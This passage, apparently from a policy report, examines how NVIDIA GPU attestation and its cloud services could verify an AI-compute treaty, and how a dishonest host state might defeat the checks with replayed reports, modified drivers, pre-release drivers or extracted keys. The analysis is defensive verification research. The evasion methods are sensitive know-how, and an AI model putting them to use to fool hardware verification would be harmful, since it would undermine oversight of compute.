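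A block that identifies the driver and firmware versions follows the records. SPDM calls such a block opaque because the manufacturer decides what it contains. The checking software reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the block and obtains NVIDIA's reference file (RIM) for each. If the GPU reported the wrong version, the software would obtain the wrong file, and the hashes would normally fail to match.

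The reference files list acceptable values by index, and a record can have more than one. Let I be the set of indices for which the two files contain active reference values. For each index i in I, let m_i be the hash in the report and A_i the set of acceptable hashes. The measurements pass only if

m_i ∈ A_i for every i in I

A single mismatch fails the report. The two files also must not both have active values at the same index, which NVIDIA's software checks separately. A record whose index is outside I has no effect on the result, so the verifying state should find out how many of the 64 records the reference files cover before treating a pass as 64 successful comparisons.

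The attestation report leaves out some facts about the GPU. CENSUS, a Greek cybersecurity company, tested H100s on Google's cloud and found that the report doesn't show, for example, whether software in the VM has allowed the GPU to accept work (*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, 2025).

### What "driver measurements" leave out

A user in the NVIDIA Developer Forums thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module, and the measurements still matched NVIDIA's reference values. The user had expected the report to cover the kernel driver, a natural assumption because NVIDIA supplies one reference file for the VBIOS and another for the driver.

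According to the reply in the thread, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. "Driver measurements" therefore refers to that firmware, including the GSP's. The reply also confirmed that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the kernel driver, which runs on the CPU. The modified driver had presumably loaded the ordinary signed firmware, so the GPU's measurements showed nothing unusual.

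A modified driver can't forge the GPU's signature, but it could leak the session keys it negotiates with the GPU or interfere with the exchange. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* calls the official driver the root of trust for attesting the GPU.

The evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU. CENSUS used Intel's technology for confidential VMs, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which produces its own signed report. The main fields are:

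- MRSEAM, a measurement of the Intel module that isolates the VM
- MRTD, a measurement of the VM's initial contents, typically its start-up firmware
- RTMR0 to RTMR3, four registers for later stages of start-up and for events while the VM runs
- REPORTDATA, 64 bytes that software in the VM can fill with a nonce or a hash

The four registers accumulate measurements. When the VM adds a hash h to a register that holds r, the new value is H(r ‖ h). Software can add entries but can't remove earlier ones, and the final value depends on every entry and their order.

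Loading a driver doesn't automatically put its hash into one of these registers, so whoever builds the VM has to set this up. CENSUS and the forum user both suggest two Linux features for this. The Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash files as the system loads them, and dm-verity checks the disk against a tree of hashes. If the top hash of the tree is among the kernel's measured start-up settings, replacing the driver on the disk requires a new top hash, which changes the register value.

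Google recommends Secure Boot, which lets the VM load only GPU drivers signed by the Linux distribution. This prevents the forum user's experiment, but a host state that configures its own VMs could turn Secure Boot off. The verifying state would therefore need evidence from the CPU's report that it was on.

CENSUS also tested how far an outsider can predict the CPU's measurements. It built a VM image from a public version of Ubuntu, calculated the expected register values, and matched RTMR1 exactly. It did not calculate RTMR0, which varied more between starts. A Google tool could reproduce MRTD, but Google hadn't published the source code of the firmware behind it, and CENSUS found no way to reproduce MRSEAM. The CPU's report can therefore close the driver gap, but the verifying state then has to rely on more components that it can't fully inspect.

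The two reports must also come from the same machine. Otherwise the host state could send a CPU report from an unmodified VM and a GPU report that an altered driver had collected on another machine. CENSUS connected them in four steps.

1. Software in the VM created a key pair and a certificate for it.
2. The software put the client's nonce and a hash of the certificate in REPORTDATA, and the CPU's attestation system signed the report.
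3. The client checked this report, including the measurements and the certificate's hash.
4. The client opened an encrypted connection using the same certificate and requested the GPU's attestation result over it.

The result in the fourth step therefore came from the VM that the CPU had described. The VM generated the GPU's nonce, which was acceptable only because the client had already checked the VM's software. A verifying state could avoid relying on that check by supplying the GPU's nonce too. Intel prefers its combined attestation to checking the GPU alone, but the combined method didn't work on Google's cloud when CENSUS ran its tests in 2025.

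### A worked example

Suppose the verifying state sends the H100 the nonce 7f3a…c21e and receives a report. The certificate chain and signature are valid. The checking software reads the version block, obtains the two reference files, and compares the values below, which are invented and shortened.

| Item | Value in the report | Expected value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 7f3a…c21e | 7f3a…c21e | Match |
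| Firmware identifier | 60d1…44b8 | 60d1…44b8 | Match |
| Record 5 | a41c…09d2 | a41c…09d2 | Match |
| Record 20 | e8b0…7713 | 3c95…f0a6 | Mismatch |

The report fails because of record 20. The verifying state can still conclude that a key certified for this GPU signed the report after the state sent the nonce, and that whatever record 5 measures has its expected value. If the nonce had been wrong instead, the most likely explanations would be an old report or a software fault.

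The two values for record 20 don't show whether the difference is trivial or serious, because changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash. The GPU might have an unusual setting or a different release of firmware that NVIDIA signed. It might also be running unauthorized firmware that got past secure boot. To find out which, the verifying state would need to know what record 20 measures.

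Real mismatches aren't always signs of tampering. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP* (lripoll96, 2026) describes an H100 on Google's cloud that failed attestation on 19 February and again on 2 March. The signature, nonce, certificates and versions all passed, and only record 9 didn't match. The expected hash began with 4b3ed0f8, but both times the GPU returned one beginning with c80a9b62. Restarting the operating system didn't help, but stopping the VM and starting it again did. Google Cloud lists the mismatch as a known issue with the same workaround, and says it is working on a fix with NVIDIA.

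Repairs can also cause attestation failures. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than 550.127.05 don't recognise the new values as valid. NVIDIA describes the resulting failures as harmless and recommends a newer driver.

If faults like these affected 1% of the GPUs at the site, 100 would fail without any tampering. An agreement would need to specify how soon the host state must correct a failure and what happens to the GPU in the meantime. Otherwise, the host state could blame tampering on a known fault. Inspectors could keep a list of wrong values with accepted explanations, since lripoll96's GPU returned the same wrong value each time, but they would have to rely on NVIDIA to explain what each value meant.

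### Blackwell GPUs, groups of GPUs and NVSwitch chips

Blackwell GPUs go through broadly the same attestation but require different software. NVIDIA's *Compatibility* page lists R575 as the minimum driver for Blackwell, except for the RTX PRO 6000, which needs R580. *GPU Claims* is out of date, since it still defines its architecture test as passing for Ampere or Hopper, although the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample also pass.

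Large AI models usually need several GPUs, and each GPU produces its own signed report. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, so the 10,000 GPUs at the site would need at least 1,250 requests. In Intel's sample, the GPUs share a nonce but have different identifiers and separate results. The response also contains a single true-or-false result for the whole group, which is convenient for a customer. The verifying state should keep the individual results so that, if a GPU fails, it can tell which one and why.

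In the usual eight-GPU Hopper server, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink through four NVSwitch chips. Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper, assigns all twelve chips to one confidential VM, and attestation then measures the switches as well as the GPUs. If the whole site used this mode, each attestation round would include reports from 10,000 GPUs and 5,000 switches.

The checking software must also confirm that these GPUs are connected to these switches. A GPU's result can include identifiers for its links to the switches. According to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, a switch's result can include the switch's identifier and identifiers for its links to the GPUs. The software can compare the two sets of identifiers to detect, for example, a report that came from a switch in another server. NVIDIA marks these fields as optional, so an agreement that relied on them would have to make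 them compulsory.

NVIDIA notes that Protected PCIe leaves data traveling between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. This encryption wasn't available at first for groups of B200s in confidential mode, but a user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. A verifying state would therefore need different rules for Hopper and Blackwell, even if every GPU on the site passed its own attestation.

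For racks that put the switches in separate trays, NVIDIA supports requests through the tray's management controller instead, and the evidence depends on an external root-of-trust chip that supplies the certificate chain. The nonce serves the same purpose.

### What an outsider cannot reproduce

Outsiders can carry out much of the procedure with their own software, including generating the nonce, checking the signature and certificates, and comparing the hashes. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announced a tool from Confident Security, a private AI company, that collects evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and from NVSwitch chips. The tool still sends the evidence to NVIDIA's service for checking.

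It is harder to find out what the records mean. NVIDIA's reference files give them generic names, such as Measurement_1 and Measurement_2, which don't identify the component or setting behind each hash. lripoll96 asked what record 9 covers and whether any documentation explains the indices. NVIDIA does explain them for some other products, including its ConnectX-8 network card. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists that card's firmware version at index 1, a hash of one controller's firmware at index 2, and a hash of configuration data at index 3. A similar table for GPUs would help the verifying state a good deal, and publishing one seems unlikely to weaken the signatures or reveal any keys.

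Even with such a table, an outsider might not be able to calculate the expected hashes. The forum user who had modified the kernel driver also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU, and the reply didn't offer a method. Anyone can hash the GSP firmware, which NVIDIA distributes as a file, but the result will match a record only if the GPU hashes the same bytes in the same order. There is no file to hash for the fuses.

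Engineers could link some of the records to particular settings and firmware versions by changing one at a time on their own GPU, requesting a new report after each change, and noting which records differ. This would work only for settings and versions that NVIDIA lets its customers change. It wouldn't identify records that never change, or show whether a piece of firmware has functions that no record measures separately.

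## The NVIDIA services that check the report

Software that checks a report from one of the site's H100s needs reference values from NVIDIA's RIM service and the status of several certificates from its OCSP service. A customer who prefers not to run the comparison can send the report to NRAS, which queries the other two services and returns a signed verdict.

NVIDIA built these services for commercial customers. A verifying state that used them would depend on NVIDIA's servers staying available and would have to accept or renegotiate NVIDIA's licence and data collection.

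### The RIM service

NVIDIA generates reference values for each driver and VBIOS release when it builds the software and puts them in a signed file. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the RIM service, the values cover fixed hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware during start-up, settings that can change while the GPU runs, code that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some proprietary data. This list gives a rough idea of what the 64 records in an H100's report contain, but doesn't match the categories to index numbers.

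The IETF wiki describes two kinds of request, one that returns a list of file identifiers and one that returns a single file. The identifier NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, for example, is for driver 535.104.05 on the chip inside the H100. A request therefore contains a software version but nothing that identifies a particular GPU. The reply contains the file, a hash, and the date of the last update.

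NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows that the file contains a list of acceptable hashes, followed by NVIDIA's signature and the certificates needed to check it. Verification software checks the signature, looks up the status of the certificates, and confirms that the file is for the version that the GPU reported.

Because NVIDIA signs the file, it doesn't matter where a copy comes from. The verifying state could download every file on the list and keep its own archive. If NVIDIA later replaced the file for an existing driver with one that accepted an additional hash, the state could notice the change by comparing the new file with its old copy, and ask for an explanation. The two states could also compare their copies, in case NVIDIA had given them different files.

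Some of the certificates in an archive would eventually expire. In the sample result that Intel published in June 2026, the certificates for the driver's reference file expire in December 2027 and those for the VBIOS file in October 2027, although the GPU's own certificate chain lasts until 9999. After those dates, an ordinary check would fail unless NVIDIA signed the files again. A state that had validated its copies earlier could keep accepting them, but it would need checking software that allowed this.

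### The OCSP service

To check a certificate, a client sends the OCSP service the certificate's serial number and hashes of the issuer's name and key, and can add a nonce. The service returns a signed response with the certificate's status (good, revoked or unknown), the time, and the period for which the response is valid. Each GPU has its own device identity certificate, so a request about that certificate shows NVIDIA which GPU the client is checking.

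NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the service includes a sample reply from September 2024 about a certificate for Hopper reference values. The reply lists the certificate's status as good and is valid for 24 hours, so anyone who relied on a saved copy could miss a revocation for up to a day. A client can avoid this by sending a new nonce, since the service then has to sign a new reply, but the sample request doesn't include a nonce.

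The key that signs these replies has its own certificate, which lasts three years in the sample. A field in that certificate exempts clients from checking whether NVIDIA has revoked it. This is a common way to avoid an endless series of checks, but someone who stole the key could sign "good" replies for revoked certificates until the key's own certificate expired.

If NVIDIA revokes a certificate in a GPU's chain, it advises the customer to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. If it revokes the certificate behind a reference file, the customer must switch to another version of the driver or VBIOS. The checking software, not the GPU, checks for revocations, so a GPU with a revoked certificate can keep computing even though it fails its checks. Revoking a certificate that many GPUs share, such as the one for a whole model, would presumably make all of them fail at once.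 NVIDIA could therefore make a site that had kept to the agreement look non-compliant without touching any of its machines.

OCSP also allows a "certificate hold", a revocation that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA uses it to mark the reference files of pre-release drivers. Until December 2024, NRAS passed GPUs that ran such drivers. Since then, according to *Releases*, NVIDIA's change log for NRAS, a client has had to opt in by adding a header to its request. The verdict contains a warning when a certificate is on hold.

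Whoever sends the request to NRAS chooses whether to allow pre-release drivers. Outside experts may never have examined the firmware that comes with these drivers. If the host state's software sent the reports, it could allow them and then pass on a favourable verdict. The verifying state should therefore send the requests itself, or at least reject any verdict that contains the warning.

### NRAS and its signed verdict

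NRAS takes a GPU's report and certificate chain, together with the nonce, and checks the signatures, certificates and measurements. It returns the results as an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a standard format for signed statements about a device. Each result in the token is called a claim.

NRAS can check several GPUs in one request. It then produces a set of claims for each GPU and an overall token that contains a hash of each set. If C₁ to Cₙ are the sets of claims, the overall token contains

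result, nonce, H(C₁), …, H(Cₙ)

where H is SHA-256. NRAS signs the overall token, so nobody can replace the claims for a failing GPU with those of another GPU without changing a hash. The token can safely pass through the host state's machines on its way to the verifying state, because tampering with it would invalidate the signature or one of the hashes.

NVIDIA has issued three versions of the claims. Version 3.0, which NRAS has supported since April 2025, separates results that earlier versions combined. The table lists the most useful claims for the running example.

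| Claim | Meaning | What the verifying state should require |
|---|---|---|
| eat_nonce | The nonce used | The nonce it sent for this check |
| ueid | An identifier for the device | A GPU in its inventory of the site |
| measres | Whether the measurements match the reference values | Success |
| secboot | Whether secure boot is on | True |
| dbgstat | Whether debug facilities are on | Disabled |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | The versions in use | A combination it has approved |
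| Certificate results | Expiry, revocation status and reason, for the GPU and both reference files | Valid, with a good OCSP status |
| Attestation warning | A certificate is on hold | Empty |

The secure-boot claim matters because secure boot prevents a GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. Debug facilities let engineers look inside a running chip and sometimes change what it does, so if they are on, hashes recorded at start-up may no longer describe the GPU's behaviour. The token gives only a one-word result for each of these claims, and NVIDIA doesn't explain which measurements the results come from.

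NVIDIA also doesn't list the claims that must hold for the overall result to be true. One of Intel's sample policies requires a true overall result and also checks secure boot and the measurements for each GPU. A verifying state should make at least these checks. It should also test that measres is "success", rather than that it isn't "fail", because NVIDIA's documentation gives "fail" as the unfavourable value while Intel's sample contains "comparison-fail".

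One claim records whether the nonce in the report matches the nonce supplied to NRAS, but whoever sends the request supplies both. A host state could therefore submit last month's report with last month's nonce, and the two would match. The verifying state can catch this only by comparing eat_nonce with the number it sent that day. Intel advises its customers not to use eat_nonce in their automated policies, which may be reasonable if their own software has already handled the nonce. A state that receives tokens from a rival still has to make the comparison, in its policy or elsewhere.

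The token omits some information an inspector would want. The first version of the claims could show which records had failed and give both hashes, but the lists of claims for versions 2.0 and 3.0 don't include this. The verifying state would have to keep the raw report to find out that record 20 didn't match.

The GPU claims don't list known security flaws either. In Intel's combined sample, the CPU's part of the result has the status "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories, while the GPU's part has only version numbers. The verifying state would need to look up for itself which GPU firmware has known flaws. The sample also shows that a service can issue a signed token for a machine that needs security updates, so a valid token doesn't necessarily mean the result is favourable.

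NRAS sometimes returns an error code and an empty set of claims instead of a verdict, for instance when it can't download a reference file or reach the OCSP service. An agreement would need a separate rule for this outcome, because treating it as a violation would punish the host state for NVIDIA's outages, while a host state that could cause such outages would benefit if the outcome were ignored.

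NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS says that the service runs in a "secure, attested enclave in the cloud", an isolated environment that can produce its own attestation reports. An NRAS error message about a missing "Nitro Attestation Document" suggests that the enclave uses Amazon's Nitro technology, which would mean the verifying state also relies on another American company.

An enclave could in principle let outsiders confirm which code produced a verdict, if they had the enclave's own report and a version of the code to compare it with. In August 2024, NVIDIA deprecated an interface called "attestation-docs", which may have provided such reports, and it isn't clear what replaced it. The change log also lists fixes for security vulnerabilities in three releases between January and April 2025, but it doesn't describe the vulnerabilities, so a verifying state could not tell from it whether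 they had affected earlier verdicts.

### Local checking

NVIDIA's page on using NRAS is titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The label makes sense for a customer worried that an intruder might alter the checking software on the customer's own machines. But a state worried about NVIDIA would probably prefer to check the reports itself.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that does the comparison on the customer's side but still gets reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA's cloud. With this software, NVIDIA no longer decides whether the report passes, and the verifying state can read the comparison code or write its own.

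In NVIDIA's arrangement, the local software both collects the evidence and checks it. A treaty would have to separate the two tasks, so that the site only collects the reports and the verifying state checks them on computers it controls. If the checking software ran on the host state's machines, the host state could modify it to always report a pass, and there would be no NRAS-signed result to compare with that report.

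Local checking also needs a connection to NVIDIA, though it relies on it less than NRAS does. According to the troubleshooting guide, users can give the local software a path to reference files on disk. Certificate status is harder to store because it goes out of date. If the connection failed, a verifying state with an archive of reference files could still use them, but any certificate status it had stored would become outdated.

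1. Reports that arrive on Monday afternoon can still pass if the state saved recent OCSP replies and its software accepts saved replies.
2. If every reply is valid for 24 hours, as in NVIDIA's sample, the last of them expires by noon on Tuesday.
3. From then on, the state can check the signatures and compare the hashes, but it can't learn whether NVIDIA has revoked anything since Monday.
4. If the site installs a driver released after the connection failed, the state has no reference file for it.

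The state could extend this period by accepting older replies. For a GPU that passed on Monday and hasn't changed, the added risk over a week or two is probably small, because revocations should be rare. But a host state that had just extracted a key from a GPU would benefit from the delay, and it might be able to cause the interruption itself. The parties should agree in advance how long a saved reply counts.

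### Trust Outpost

NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, software that stores reference files and OCSP data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for very large deployments, for organisations whose data must stay in one country, and for "air-gapped" systems, which have no outside network connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

This sounds close to what a treaty would need, since a verifying state could check reports without contacting NVIDIA for each one. But everything in the cache still comes from NVIDIA, and somebody has to refresh it, presumably by carrying the data in by hand if the network is air-gapped. NVIDIA's short description doesn't cover how long the stored data stays valid or what happens when it expires.

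Storing OCSP replies also weakens one of the usual checks. Version 3.0 of the claims records whether the nonce in an OCSP reply matches the nonce in the request. A stored reply can't match a new request, because NVIDIA signed it before the client chose the nonce. A cache must therefore either skip this check or get a new reply from NVIDIA. If it skips the check, the verifying state would have to rely on the validity period instead.

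A host state that controlled the Trust Outpost cache couldn't forge a reference file or an OCSP reply, but it could hide a revocation until the older "good" reply expired. A verifying state that wanted to use Trust Outpost should therefore run its own copy.

The arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who compares the hashes | What still comes from NVIDIA | If the connection to NVIDIA fails |
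|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS | NVIDIA | Everything, including the verdict | No new verdicts |
| Local checking | The verifying state | Reference files and certificate status | Checks can continue with stored files until the OCSP replies expire |
| Trust Outpost | The verifying state | The same data, through a cache, and permission to use the software | Checks can continue for an unspecified time, but not for new versions missing from the cache |

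### Checkers from other companies

Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, normally relies on NRAS to verify the GPU. It checks the certificate on the token NRAS returns and puts NVIDIA's claims inside its own token. Only NVIDIA has verified the GPU, even though the result has signatures from both companies.

Intel's service does let customers write policies that test individual claims. In one of Intel's examples, one GPU in a group passes and another fails because its versions don't match the reference files. Intel suggests that a customer might quarantine the failing GPU or take it offline. A verifying state couldn't do either at a foreign site and would have to ask the host state to act.

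Intel warns that if NRAS is slow, the nonce may expire before the attestation finishes, and it recommends that clients retry. Intel's optional local component avoids the call to NRAS, but as of June 2026 Intel was still improving the component's error handling.

### Access keys and the August 2025 deadline

At first, anybody could query these services without an account, and the IETF wiki records successful queries to the RIM service in April 2025. NVIDIA then announced that from August 15, 2025 it would require API keys, which are codes that link a request to a registered account, for RIM, OCSP and NRAS. The notice is inconsistent. NVIDIA describes the keys as required but adds that after that date it will limit the rate of requests without valid keys, which would be unnecessary if it refused them.

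Later evidence suggests that NVIDIA imposed the limits but not a complete ban, at least for NRAS. In January 2025, NRAS began checking authorisation but still processed every request regardless of the result. Ten days before the deadline, NVIDIA changed the format in which clients send their keys. But in its June 2026 documentation, Intel still describes the NRAS key as optional. It strongly recommends a key for production use and warns that without one, NVIDIA doesn't guarantee availability and may slow down requests.

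It is less clear whether the other two services require a key. The example commands in the RIM guide include one but the sample OCSP command doesn't, and neither establishes what happens to a client without a key.

At the site in the running example, a round of checks takes at least 1,250 requests, and the verifying state might want to finish it within a few hours. Because of the rate limits, the state would almost certainly need a key, and therefore an account that NVIDIA could restrict or close.

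### Licence terms

The current terms for confidential computing, which NVIDIA (2026) last modified on September 4, cover Trust Outpost, the attestation software, and all three services. Development use is free, but commercial use requires a paid enterprise licence, which includes a service level agreement. The terms don't mention governments that verify treaties. A verifying state that depended on the services every day would probably want the paid licence, at least for the service level agreement.

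Several clauses would be awkward for a state. Customers must keep records of their production use for at least three years after the subscription ends, and NVIDIA or an independent auditor can inspect them, normally no more than once a year. Customers also agree to disclose information to NVIDIA as needed to ensure appropriate security measures. A foreign ministry would probably want to negotiate both points.

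Other clauses would help. A company that offers a service based on these tools may not stop its users from going directly to NVIDIA. If it stores NVIDIA's output for them, it may not alter that output while presenting it as NVIDIA's, and it must tell them promptly about revocations and publish how often it refreshes the stored data. A host state's cloud company could still break these duties, since they are only contractual, but an agreement could include the same rules.

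The September terms contain no suspension or export clause. NVIDIA may still have the right to cut a customer off, because the terms are an exhibit to a general software agreement that NVIDIA (2026) modified in May, and that agreement could contain clauses the exhibit doesn't repeat. US export law also applies to NVIDIA whether or not a contract mentions it.

NVIDIA's cloud agreement gives an idea of the powers the company reserves elsewhere. A separate set of terms from January 2025 falls under that agreement, and in it NVIDIA (2025) offers the attestation services free for research and development but not for production. The September 2026 terms also cover free development use, and neither document explains how the two sets of terms relate.

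Under its cloud agreement, as modified in September 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), NVIDIA may terminate a customer's service with written notice if it reasonably judges this necessary to comply with laws and regulations. It may suspend access for the same reason, and in some cases may notify the customer only afterwards. It can withdraw a free service at any time for any reason.

The service agreement also requires customers to comply with US export controls and sanctions. Customers may not provide the service to embargoed countries or to known military or military-intelligence users contrary to US trade rules. An AI agreement that covered military data centres could therefore conflict with NVIDIA's ordinary terms.

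The cloud agreement would also restrict security researchers, because it forbids reverse engineering and requires customers to get NVIDIA's written approval before they test the service or disclose the results. Disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. In most cases, NVIDIA's liability is limited to the fees paid over the previous year or 100 dollars, whichever is greater, so the limit for a free user is 100 dollars.

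None of these clauses shows that NVIDIA would cut off a government that relied on its services. They were written for ordinary customers, and the parties to a treaty could negotiate their own contract. But if the US government ordered NVIDIA to stop serving a state, a contract probably wouldn't override the order. Compliant GPUs would still produce correct reports, but the verifying state would have to check them using whatever files and certificate data it had saved.

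### What NVIDIA collects

The privacy notice for RIM and NRAS says that NVIDIA collects IP addresses and information about the GPU, including its unique identity and the certificates that identify it. NVIDIA says it uses the data for providing the service, security, debugging and troubleshooting. It promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes, but sets no fixed period.

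The September 2026 terms add service metadata, attestation data and telemetry from NVIDIA's software. They also list the "device unique identity key pair" among the information that NVIDIA may collect. A key pair normally includes the private key, which NVIDIA says never leaves a Blackwell GPU, so NVIDIA probably meant only the public key. A verifying state should still ask NVIDIA to confirm this, since anyone with a copy of the private key could certify a false attestation key for that GPU.

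If the whole site used NRAS, NVIDIA could learn roughly how many GPUs the site had, which firmware they ran, when somebody checked them and which ones failed. The IP address would also reveal something about the sender's network, although it's a poor guide to where a chip is. A host state might regard much of this as sensitive, especially if its armed forces also used the site.

The states could reduce what NVIDIA sees. If the verifying state collected the reports and sent them from its own network, NVIDIA would receive that state's IP address rather than the site's. If the verifying state checked the reports locally, NVIDIA wouldn't receive them at all. It would still see which device certificates the state looked up through OCSP, and over time those lookups could reveal most of the site's inventory. Trust Outpost might hide the timing of individual checks, but its cache must get each certificate's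 status from NVIDIA at some point.

### What each operator can observe, refuse or change

Some misuse of these services would leave traces. If the verifying state kept every raw report, it could repeat NRAS's comparison and expose a false verdict. If it archived the reference files, it could use NVIDIA's signature on a changed file as evidence. It could also use the signed OCSP reply to show that NVIDIA had revoked a certificate, but it could not independently check whether the revocation was justified. A service's refusal to answer would be hard to distinguish from a technical fault.

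| Service and operator | Can observe | Can refuse | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIM service (NVIDIA) | IP address, account if the client uses a key, versions requested | To supply a file, or to publish one for a given version | Which hashes count as correct, by signing a new file |
| OCSP service (NVIDIA) | IP address, certificates checked and so the GPUs they belong to | To answer | A certificate's status, including placing or lifting a hold |
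| NRAS (NVIDIA) | IP address, account, and the full report with its device identity, versions, measurements and nonce | To return a verdict, or to return it quickly | The verdict and the rules behind it |
| Trust Outpost (whoever runs the cache) | Queries from local checking software | To pass on new files or revocations | How often the cache refreshes, but not the signed contents |
| Intel Trust Authority (Intel) | The CPU's and GPU's evidence | To issue a combined token | Its verdict on the CPU and the contents of its own token |

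## How well the protections hold against the machine's owner

Suppose that NVIDIA is honest, its signing keys are safe, its firmware works as claimed, and its services give correct answers. Suppose also that the host state, which owns the 10,000 GPUs, wants the verifying state to receive good reports while the site does something the agreement forbids. The host can install any software on the servers, open them, and take as long as it needs.

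NVIDIA designed confidential computing to resist a machine's owner, but mainly an owner who wants to read a customer's data. A dishonest host state seldom needs to do that, because the workload is its own. It needs to change what the monitored machines do without changing their measurements, or to obtain a key for signing false measurements. Flaws that let the owner alter or impersonate a machine are therefore serious, while a flaw that only exposes the workload's data may be harmless for checking compliance.

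### The adversary NVIDIA planned for

The threat model behind NVIDIA's design, as Gu and colleagues describe it, starts from those for Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs and adds attacks on the GPU. The adversary may have physical access to the server and control its start-up firmware, operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). The adversary can also read and change traffic between the CPU and the GPU, alter the GPU's settings through the server's management controller, move a GPU from one confidential VM to another, or pull it out of its slot. An engineer at the site would ordinarily have the access to do any of this.

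NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service, because anyone who controls a server can switch it off. A cloud customer would lose some time to an outage, but the exclusion would be a bigger problem under a treaty. A GPU that sends no report may be broken, idle or doing forbidden work, and NVIDIA's design doesn't help the verifying state tell which. An agreement would have to limit how many GPUs could fail to report and for how long.

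The model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections or the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Gu and colleagues explain that modern packaging makes such work difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That risk would deter somebody with one stolen GPU more than it would deter the host state, which has 10,000 and may be able to buy more. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of about $30,000 for an H100, so ruining 100 for practice would cost about $3 million. Even an attack that ruined the chip might succeed, because if the host state extracted the chip's keys first, a program that held them could answer challenges in the chip's place.

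Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry and vetted technicians among the measures that physically secure a data centre. At this site, the host state controls entry and vets the technicians.

### Why the GPU depends on the CPU

In confidential mode, the driver inside the confidential VM configures the GPU and sends it all of its work. The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so data passes through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that both can access. The VM encrypts the data before putting it in the buffer, and the GPU copies it into its own protected memory and decrypts it.

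Encryption protects the data from anyone who watches the buffer, but not from somebody inside the VM, who has the keys and can give the GPU any order the driver could. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the VM effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. The verifying state also needs evidence from the CPU, because the GPU's report doesn't cover the driver or any other software in the VM. If the host state can forge the CPU's report, a genuine GPU report will show only that the chip has loaded approved firmware.

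NVIDIA's white paper lists Intel CPUs with TDX and AMD CPUs with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) as compatible with Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. For AMD, it recommends SEV-SNP, a newer version that adds protection against memory tampering. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both technologies. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on SEV-SNP and four on TDX, published between 2022 and 2026, and note that the fixes are firmware and microcode updates. The host state would install these updates at this site, so the verifying state should require the CPU's report to show recent versions.

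### Experiments on the H100

Gu and colleagues tested how much an H100 in confidential mode reveals to a hostile host. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but their software could assign only one GPU to a confidential VM, so the results don't cover groups of GPUs.

First they scanned the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that set how the hardware behaves or show its status. Software on the host normally reaches them through a 16-megabyte window called BAR0. A program read the whole window 4 bytes at a time, for a total of 4,194,304 positions, once in ordinary mode and once in confidential mode.

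| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 positions) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of positions that returned a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, which is good evidence that NVIDIA's firewall for these registers works. The remaining 1,042 aren't necessarily dangerous, because the GPU needs to leave some registers open so that the host can manage it. Gu and colleagues identified a harmless use for at least one, which shows the driver where the latest memory-fault record is. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of the others do, and they ask it to explain them.

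The program only read the registers. Knowing which registers the host can write to, and what happens when it does, would be more useful for a treaty, because a state gains little by reading the status of its own chip.

In the second experiment, the team recorded all the commands that the driver sent to the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, and identified them using definitions of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development software. They then examined the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile owner would. The driver had encrypted each command's contents but not its metadata, including its sequence number, its length in queue elements, and the pointers to the next command. When a command took up more than one element, an observer could infer its type with high accuracy.

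A host state would learn little from this about a workload it had chosen itself. The pointers are more worrying because the host can change them. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The attacker couldn't write new commands without the session key. The team doesn't report a trial in which the GPU accepted such a change and did something harmful, and it doesn't establish whether the sequence numbers would expose the change. The case to look for would be a command that switches on a restriction and that the host could make the GPU skip.

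The third experiment timed 4,394 memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP, 453 reads and 3,941 writes, over the whole life of a VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of that time went to the fixed overhead of issuing the command. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Somebody watching the channel could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, but could not use the timing to read or change the data. This is a possible leak for a cloud customer to consider, but it is close to irrelevant when a host state is watching its own work.

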